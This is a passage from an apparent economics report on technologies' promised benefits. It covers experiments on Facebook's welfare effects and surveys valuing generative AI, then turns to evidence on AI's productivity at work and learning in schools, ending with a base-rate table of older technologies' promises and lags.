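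Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues used both methods on the same people in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited Americans who spent more than 15 minutes a day on Facebook and asked how much they would need to be paid to stay off it for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. Among those willing to do it for $102 or less, the researchers randomly chose whom to pay to stay off Facebook.

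Participants who left Facebook scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing than those who stayed, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. They spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook less than they had before it.

People could ask a high price to leave Facebook and still feel better after leaving, because they may value news or contact with distant relatives even if these don't make them happier. But the drop in later use suggests some people had been using Facebook out of habit, or had overestimated how much they would miss it. The experiment can't show how leaving would affect people who wanted more than $102 to do so, and they account for much of the total surplus. Participants also knew they had left and reported their own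 mood, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected.

Two larger experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left either platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, although this breakdown was exploratory. These results make a large average harm to adults' mood unlikely, at least over a few weeks, but they also don't show the gain in wellbeing that the prices might suggest.

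### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Someone who stays off Facebook still lives among people who use it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses the platform's early years to study what happens when a whole community joins. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and opened to the general public in September 2006. The paper combines the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health, and compares changes at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

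Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this with a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and with about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The harm seemed to grow with the length of exposure, which was at most two and a half years. It was greater among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that Facebook led them to compare their social lives unfavourably with those of their peers.

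The weakest point is the comparison between colleges. Dean Eckles, who had previously worked for Facebook, points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) that the result depends heavily on comparing students at places like Harvard and Duke with those at community colleges. The earliest colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without them, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Braghieri and colleagues replied that those students had used Facebook longest, so leaving them out could hide part of a real effect. That is possible, but students at such different colleges might still have followed different trends without Facebook.

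Early Facebook had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts, so the study is weak evidence about present-day platforms. The study came out 18 years after Facebook launched at Harvard. Students answered the health survey during the rollout, so most of the delay came after the data were collected.

### Users who would pay for an app to disappear

People may also ask a high price to quit social media because quitting alone is unpleasant. A student who quits Instagram while everyone else stays may miss invitations and gossip, and would want compensation for that even if she wished nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students.

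The researchers first asked how much money each student would want to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed. They then asked about a shutdown covering all participating students at the same university, which they said would happen if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would want $55 | would want $47 |
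| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average user is $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when no one does. Leaving alone would make the user another $55 worse off, for a total loss of $79, so staying is the better choice even though the user would prefer that TikTok did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A standard surplus estimate would count the $55 as a benefit and omit the $24 loss.

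In the same test, students placed a large positive value on map apps even when everyone would lose them, so they were not just objecting to technology in general. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wished the platform did not exist.

The size of the trap is uncertain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the shutdown study, and they may have been unusually tired of the apps. Their answers are also not fully consistent. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for a shared shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may want a month's break with their classmates but not want the app gone for good. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for a shared shutdown and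 57% would prefer a world without Instagram.

### What generative AI is worth to its users

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson later applied the surplus method to generative AI. In an August 2025 article for *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimated that Americans had gained about $97 billion from it in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the main vendors. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives the calculation:

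82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $97 billion a year

The $98 is an average, and the typical user wanted far less. In Collis's figures, 55.9% of users would turn down $1 to give up every AI tool for a month, 42.1% would turn down $20, and 12.2% would turn down $400. Joining Collis's seven price points with straight lines reproduces the $98 average, and about half of it comes from the range between $150 and $400. The national total therefore depends heavily on the minority who turned down large offers.

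Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, have since updated the estimate.

| Survey | Average per month | Median per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

The $98 average in the paper is from July 2025. The median in a smaller survey cited there, from December 2024, was only $0.52, so the $97 billion figure for 2024 may be too high. By July 2026 the annual total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, and the growth came from new users.

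Unlike the Facebook experiments, the AI surveys used only hypothetical offers. This might make the estimate too low, since Collis reports that Facebook users' valuations were 3.5 times higher when the offers were real. It could also make the estimate too high, because a person can refuse a hypothetical $500 without thinking hard about it. In March 2026, 12% of respondents refused that amount, which was the largest offer, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues reason that some of them would have wanted much more. The researchers applied the survey answers to AI users in general, but the respondents came from an online survey panel, and such people may rely on AI more than the average user.

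The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found probably matters less for AI. Most respondents used AI to look up information, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses little if the neighbours do the same. In this respect, AI resembles the map apps. Chatbots also don't show students their classmates' social lives, so the social comparisons that seem to have hurt students on Facebook mostly don't apply.

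Competition at work or in education may inflate the value people place on AI. Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs. An employee might want a large sum to give it up while colleagues keep it, yet be no worse off if nobody had it. The surveys asked only about giving up AI individually, so forecasters can't use them to separate this pressure from a real gain. Some of the value to workers may also come from finishing paid work faster. If that raises their output or wages, a forecaster who adds the surplus to an estimate of AI's effect on productivity will count part of the benefit twice.

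The amount of money people would want for giving up a product can differ from what it does for their wellbeing, and this is fully true of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out "digital addiction" and any loss of expertise. A person who relies on a chatbot so heavily that her own writing gets worse may want more money to give it up, which would count as a larger benefit in the estimate.

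### Verdicts and lags

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2012 that the company's mission was "to make the world more open and connected". That implies that people would value the service and, less directly, that it would improve their lives. The lags start in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

| | Facebook: value to each user | Facebook: users' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
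| Promise | A more connected world, with no size or date (2012) | Implied by the same promise |
| Speed of adoption | 775 US colleges by 2006; 2.27 billion users by 2018 | The same |
| Benefit lag | None; people valued it enough to join from the start | None, because no average gain came |
| Evidence lag | About 13 years | About 14 years |
| Verdict | Arrived as promised | Did not arrive |

This assessment of the platform's value to users assumes that other people keep using it. The assessment might be less favorable if the comparison were with a world without the platform, as it was for TikTok among the students.

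There is a strong case that generative AI provides the first kind of benefit, at least for the minority of users who would want a large sum to give it up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the $172 billion as a sign that rapid uptake "is translating into real value", which is fair if value means what people would want in return for giving AI up. These surveys cannot show whether AI improves its users' wellbeing. Researchers could test this much as they did with Facebook, by paying a random half of willing users to give up chatbots for a month or two and asking both halves how they feel.

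## Generative AI at work and in schools since 2022

The sums that Americans would want to be paid to give up generative AI suggest that they value using it. But employers and education ministries are mostly acting on claims that it will help workers produce more and pupils learn more. The rollout began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers have had only four years to test these claims, and all the conclusions below are provisional.

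### How fast people adopted it

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40% of respondents in the first survey had used it. By comparison, 20% of people used the internet after two years, and 20% used a personal computer after three.

The quarterly figures below come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and its companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The 2024 figure is now higher than first reported. The last row is from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the same economists run.

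| Survey | Adults who use it at all | Workers who use it for work |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

According to the tracker, use of generative AI at work reached about 44% in a third of the time personal computers took. Much of this difference is probably due to cost, because a firm in the 1980s had to buy a machine for every desk, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Rapid adoption is a poor predictor of benefits, as computer-aided detection and free online courses showed.

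The fall in work use between May and August 2026 is hard to explain. Each survey includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop of almost five points. Use rose over the same months of 2025, so summer holidays are an unlikely cause. But this is a single reading, and results from other surveys are mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites one that found falling use at work and another, by Gallup, that found continued growth.

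Estimates of adoption by firms vary even more. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compared three surveys from late 2025. The surveys found that about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

These figures can all be right, because they count different things. For example, an economy might have one firm of 910 workers, half of whom use AI, and nine firms of ten workers each that don't use it. Only 10% of firms would have adopted AI, but that one firm would employ 91% of workers, and about 46% of workers would use AI. The Federal Reserve's economists also point to differences in the survey questions, and to people who may say they use AI because it sounds good. A vendor can truthfully quote the largest figure, so a forecaster should check which one a claim relies on.

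### How much of the work involves AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask workers how many hours they spend using AI and how much time it saves them. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours involving AI rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Reported time savings rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours. Both were lower in August 2026, at 5.3% and 2.1%.

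For a 40-hour week, the August figures amount to about two hours of AI use and 50 minutes saved, averaged over users and non-users. They also imply that an hour's work with AI would have taken about 1.4 hours without it (1 + 2.1 ÷ 5.3).

If employers turned all the saved time into extra output, output per hour would be about 2% higher than without AI, a gain built up over almost four years. Since 2024 the saving has risen by only about half a percentage point, which would add roughly 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. A change that small is hard to detect in national statistics, as the effect of computers was in 1987. The real effect could be smaller, since workers may overestimate the time they save or use it to take longer breaks.

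In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they regularly used AI for. The economists describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The St. Louis Fed's summary of the same name (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have adoption rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

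Workers most commonly use AI to read documents for technical information (61.3% of those who do this task) and to prepare research reports (60.7%). Workers in hands-on jobs use AI least, but use is also low in some office jobs. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use it, although a common measure of how suitable a job is for AI predicts 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes may explain the gap.

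Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. Bick and colleagues suggest that people must spend time learning the technology before they can apply it more widely. This learning is a small-scale form of complementary investment. If this explanation is right, workers will use AI more as they gain experience. But experienced users may also be the people who found AI most helpful from the start.

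### Customer support

The best-known evidence of a gain at work predates ChatGPT. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

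With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained most, improving in both speed and quality. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers think the software passed on the best agents' habits to newcomers.

Customer support was a favourable setting because agents handled many similar requests by text, and the company already recorded the results. Like the fishermen in Kerala, agents could use the new information without reorganising their work. A forecaster shouldn't expect the same gain in jobs where tasks vary more or the results are harder to check. The models have also improved a lot since 2021, so the gain from today's software could exceed 15%.

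### Software developers

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried several ways of measuring what they gain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports its first trial, which followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

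That slowdown is out of date, because the developers used AI models from early 2025, which were far weaker than current ones. They also worked on mature projects with which they had an average of five years' experience. The trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, because the developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points just after doing the work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the original developers (95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a lack of benefit.

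METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. If AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and not affect the others, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of those five tasks, the measured saving is only about 14%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI less attractive.

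In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work (METR 2026). The median answer for speed was three times faster, but the median answers for value were only 1.4 to 2 times higher, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference is that AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to do. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive data display that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs it.

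Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

In the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models help more on such a task. But it is a pilot with one task, and nobody worked without AI, so forecasters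 can't use it to estimate how much faster people work with AI than without it.

A faster programmer may also create work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data don't come from a randomized trial, so other changes on the teams may have contributed. Still, a firm that counts only the code its developers finish will overestimate its gain.

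Current models also struggle with some complete assignments. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including two of the strongest, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that falls short can still save an employee time, but someone has to check and finish its work.

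### What executives report

If gains on individual tasks add up, firms should eventually see higher output per worker. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but about 90% of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

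American executives gave a more favourable account in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), by Salomé Baslandze and colleagues. They estimated the average gain from AI at 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026.

The two results are hard to reconcile. If only one firm in ten had gained, those firms would need an average gain of 18% to bring the overall average to 1.8%. The surveys covered different firms, countries and periods, and some executives may report no effect when asked a yes-or-no question but estimate a small one when asked for a number.

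Baslandze and colleagues also found that the productivity gains implied by firms' figures were smaller than those their executives perceived. The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to catch up with better work, as it would if AI helped a firm design a product that it had not yet sold. A delay would also fit the productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganisation before it produces anything they can sell. But the gap could equally mean that executives overestimate the gain, as METR's developers did. Measured gains should catch up over the next year or two if revenue is merely late, but not if executives are overestimating.

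Public statements by companies are less informative than either survey, because executives have a reason to tell investors that an expensive technology is working. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effect on productivity is not clear in aggregate data.

Comparisons between industries are more encouraging. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found a similar association between an industry's use of AI and its productivity in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI was the cause, and industries that adopt new software quickly may have been improving anyway. They found no clear association between AI use and employment.

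### The national figures

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. It is faster than the roughly 1.5% a year of the two decades before the computer boom, but slower than the 3% a year during the boom.

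In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, published in November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board concluded that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread, and note that most firms use AI little or not at all. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it reflects little of the second half of the year.

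The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, and employs 1.8% of workers.

However, output per worker in the sector had already grown by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, so the increase that needs explaining is about six percentage points. Some of it may come from selling AI, because the sector includes software publishers and the data centres that run AI models. Economists had the same problem with computer makers in the 1990s. To show that using AI raises productivity, researchers would need to separate the companies that sell AI from the broadcasters and publishers that buy it.

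#### Would the statistics reveal a boom?

Weak national productivity figures are less discouraging than they look, because the same figures were slow to show the last boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) models the economy as switching between long periods of high and low productivity growth. Growth varies from quarter to quarter within each period, so the model can only estimate the probability that the economy is now in a high-growth period.

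For the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on labour productivity but 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). The difference suggests that workers have been producing more mainly because firms have given them more equipment and software. TFP is the better test of whether AI has made the economy more efficient.

The economists then tested what their model would have found during the computer boom. With data only up to the end of 1997, the probabilities were rising, and the estimate based on labour productivity was again more optimistic. But there was no clear sign of a sustained boom, even though the faster growth had already lasted more than two years. Someone working in 1997 would have been less certain still, because the test used figures that statisticians revised later.

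The mixed figures of 2026 are not evidence that AI has failed, nor are they strong evidence of a coming boom. The San Francisco Fed compares the present with one period that turned into a boom, but it doesn't report how often similar signals faded. A forecaster would also need to count those cases to judge how much the resemblance matters.

### Code and research progress at AI companies

AI companies use their own products more intensively than almost anyone, so their gains could show what other firms will see later. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

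Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, which is a reason to believe the number. But it measures activity, while the benefit that matters to Anthropic is how much faster its models improve. Engineers may now write code for jobs that were not worth doing before, and AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

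Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even so, a doubling of progress alongside a 45-fold increase in code illustrates well how much an effect can shrink between use and outcome. The two figures have different starting dates, so their ratio would be meaningless.

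By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though its AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited one recent model's unusually high score to more computing power and to investment in its organisation.

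However, in an interview published at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The company may have changed its view as new results came in, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more loosely than the lab's researchers wrote. The October report deserves more weight because it compared progress over time and went against the company's commercial interest in appearing to be ahead.

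### Mathematical discoveries

AI has already delivered one large benefit that productivity figures don't measure. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. It shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

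National accounts barely record such an advance. OpenAI's spending on researchers and electricity enters the statistics, but the proof does not, because anyone can use it for free. If engineers later use the mathematics to design a better pump, the gain will appear in the pump maker's output, perhaps decades later, and nobody will trace it back to the proof. Carollo and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that AI may speed up research generally, which would raise productivity over a much longer period than they studied.

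### A tutor for every pupil

Supporters of AI in schools have revived the promise Coursera's founders made. In his 2023 talk *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Salman Khan, founder of the teaching website Khan Academy, predicted "the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". He proposed giving every pupil a personal AI tutor and, like Coursera co-founder Daphne Koller, cited Benjamin Bloom's result for human tutoring.

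#### Practice and unaided performance

A chatbot can help a pupil finish an exercise without teaching them anything. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In maths practice sessions in 2023, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some used only their books and notes. All then sat an exam without AI.

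| Compared with pupils without AI | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer, so they practised less than their practice scores suggested. The version with hints prevented most of the harm, but pupils who used it did much better in practice sessions and no better in the exam. Measuring only the practice sessions would have made both chatbots look successful.

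The software in that experiment is now old, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, found a similar problem with a newer assistant. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a programming library they hadn't used before. Those randomly given AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and they weren't significantly faster. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, though they chose how to use it. The participants were working adults and took the quiz straight away, so the result is only indirect evidence about schools.

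#### The trial in Nigeria

The most favourable well-known result comes from a World Bank trial in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes after-school sessions in which secondary pupils in Benin City practised English with Microsoft Copilot for six weeks in 2024. Teachers supervised them and suggested what to ask. Pupils assigned to the programme by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations (SD) higher in English than the control group. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, they scored 0.31 SD higher.

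An effect of 0.23 SD is large for an education trial. The researchers equate the result with one and a half to two years of schooling, but that comparison depends as much on how little pupils there learn in a normal year as on how well the programme worked. The English result is the better one to use, because pupils who had spent six weeks with a chatbot would naturally know more about AI.

The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial measures the combined effect of more time, a supervising teacher and the chatbot. The same sessions with a textbook might have achieved part of the gain. A school that already runs after-school classes can expect a smaller gain from adding AI to them. As with other small, short trials, the effect would probably also be smaller at scale.

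AI may be more useful when a human tutor supervises it. *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025) describes a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the teaching company Eedi with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted. Pupils who received this help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those helped by human tutors alone. The trial was small and Google makes the AI, so the result justifies a larger trial but not a rollout.

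#### Very large averages

Reviews of research on ChatGPT report much larger benefits than these trials. *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments and found an average gain in academic performance of 0.71 SD. That is seven times the median effect in education trials and more than four times a similar review's 2016 estimate for school laptops, which proved too optimistic.

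*ChatGPT in Education* (2025), by Joshua Weidlich, Dragan Gašević and colleagues, criticises the studies behind such averages. Many don't explain what pupils did with ChatGPT or what the comparison group did instead, so a reader can't tell what caused the difference. Some also score work that pupils produced while they had access to the chatbot. In the Turkish experiment, that would mean counting the 48% gain in practice and leaving out the 17% loss in the exam. Combining more such studies makes the average more precise, but it still doesn't measure learning.

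#### National rollouts

Some governments are bringing AI into schools before better evidence is available. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with a plan to give about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades access to AI tools and to train 3,000 teachers. The training is a sensible precaution after Peru's experience with laptops, but nobody has yet had time to learn which ways of teaching with chatbots work.

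A rollout that reaches nearly every school at once is also hard to evaluate, because few similar schools are left without the technology. A government could instead hold a lottery, as Peru did, to choose which schools get AI a year before the rest, and learn about its first-year effects at little extra cost. It should have pupils take tests without AI, or it will risk repeating the mistake of judging them by their practice scores.

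### Provisional verdicts and lags

The lags for use at work start in 2024, when the first survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that a third of workers already used generative AI. Wide adoption is only about two years old, while the benefits of earlier technologies lagged behind wide adoption by about eight years for computers and about ten for electric motors.

| Claim | Promise | Speed of adoption | Benefit lag | Evidence lag | Provisional verdict |
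|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster work on particular tasks | 24% less time, by developers' own forecast (2025) | 33% of workers in 2024, about 41% in August 2026 | None in customer support | None; the first good study used data from before wide adoption | Arrived only under certain conditions |
| Higher productivity in firms | 3.0% in 2026, by executives' average forecast | About 18% of firms by the end of 2025 | Unknown | No adequate result yet | Cannot be told |
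| Faster national productivity growth | Many forecasts, with different sizes and dates | As for tasks | Unknown; no clear gain after two years | No adequate result yet | Cannot be told |
| Faster progress at AI companies | Quicker research, usually with no size or date | AI writes most code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Unknown | No adequate result yet | Cannot be told; probably real at Anthropic |
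| New mathematical results | Discoveries, usually with no size or date | Not needed for the benefit | None | None; computers can check the proofs | Arrived as promised |
| Better learning in schools | A personal tutor for every pupil (2023) | About 20,000 Estonian pupils in the plan's first year | Unknown | No adequate result yet for a national rollout | Cannot be told |

How much generative AI helps with a task depends on the kind of work and the worker's experience. METR would probably find a larger gain for developers if it repeated its trial with current models and without losing the people who rely on AI most, since its researchers think the second trial underestimated the gain.

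The executives' forecast of 3.0% for 2026 will be the first of these predictions that can be checked. The better test is whether revenue per worker rises faster at the firms that reported the largest gains than at similar firms that reported none. The executives' own opinions won't be enough, because in 2025 they perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed.

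## What the cases show together

The verdicts on generative AI are provisional, and those on productivity and school learning are still *cannot be told*. Older technologies have a longer record, so forecasters can use them to estimate a base rate. The table below lists 16 promises about eight older technologies. It leaves out the AI tested in Swedish breast screening because a base rate for AI should come from other technologies.

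### Sixteen promises

| Kind of benefit | Promise | Adoption period | Benefit lag | Evidence lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Electric motors: more output | 1899–1929 | About 10 years | About 50 years | Late or smaller |
| Productivity | Computers: faster growth | 1977–late 1990s | About 8 years | About 13 years | Late or smaller |
| Productivity | Health records: lower spending | 2008–2018 | No such gain | About 3 years | Did not arrive |
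| Learning | Laptops in Peru: better schooling | 2008–2009 | No gain | About 3 years | Did not arrive |
| Learning | Laptops in rich countries: better results | 2012–2018 (Sweden) | Up to 3 years, in one district | About 9 years | Under certain conditions |
| Learning | Free online courses: university for everyone | 2012–2013 | No such gain | About 6 years | Did not arrive |
| Learning | Georgia Tech's online degree: wider access | 2014–2021 | Immediate | About 4 years | As promised |
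| Health | Health records: fewer harmful drug reactions | 2008–2018 | Unknown | No result yet | Cannot be told |
| Health | Health records: better hospital care | 2008–2018 | About 2 years | About 7 years | Late or smaller |
| Health | Computer-aided detection: more cancers found | 2001–2008 | No gain | About 8 years | Did not arrive |
| Welfare | Mobile phones: similar fish prices in nearby markets | 1997–2001 | A few weeks | About 10 years | As promised |
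| Welfare | M-Pesa: access to financial services | 2007–2016 | Immediate | None | As promised |
| Welfare | M-Pesa: less poverty | 2007–2016 | At most 7 years | About 9 years | Under certain conditions |
| Welfare | Course certificates: better jobs | 2012–2022 | Unknown | About 11 years | Under certain conditions |
| Welfare | Facebook: value to each user | 2004–2018 | Immediate | About 13 years | As promised |
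| Welfare | Facebook: users' wellbeing | 2004–2018 | No gain | About 14 years | Did not arrive |

Some promises could belong to more than one kind. Lower health spending counts as productivity here because RAND expected hospitals to provide care with fewer resources. Fish prices count as welfare because they changed what fishermen earned and what shoppers paid.

| | As promised | Late or smaller | Under certain conditions | Did not arrive | Cannot be told | Benefit lag | Evidence lag |
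|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8–10 years | 3–50 years |
| Learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0–3 years | 3–9 years |
| Health | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | About 2 years | 7–8 years |
| Welfare | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0–7 years | 0–14 years |
| All | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0–10 years | 0–50 years |

The benefit lags cover only the promises that led to some gain. An estimate that employers will see a return in eight to ten years, based on motors and computers, leaves out electronic health records, which never produced the savings RAND had forecast.

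The median evidence lag is about nine years. Two of the lags were three years; one depended on Peru's lottery and the other on hospitals that had bought electronic records early.

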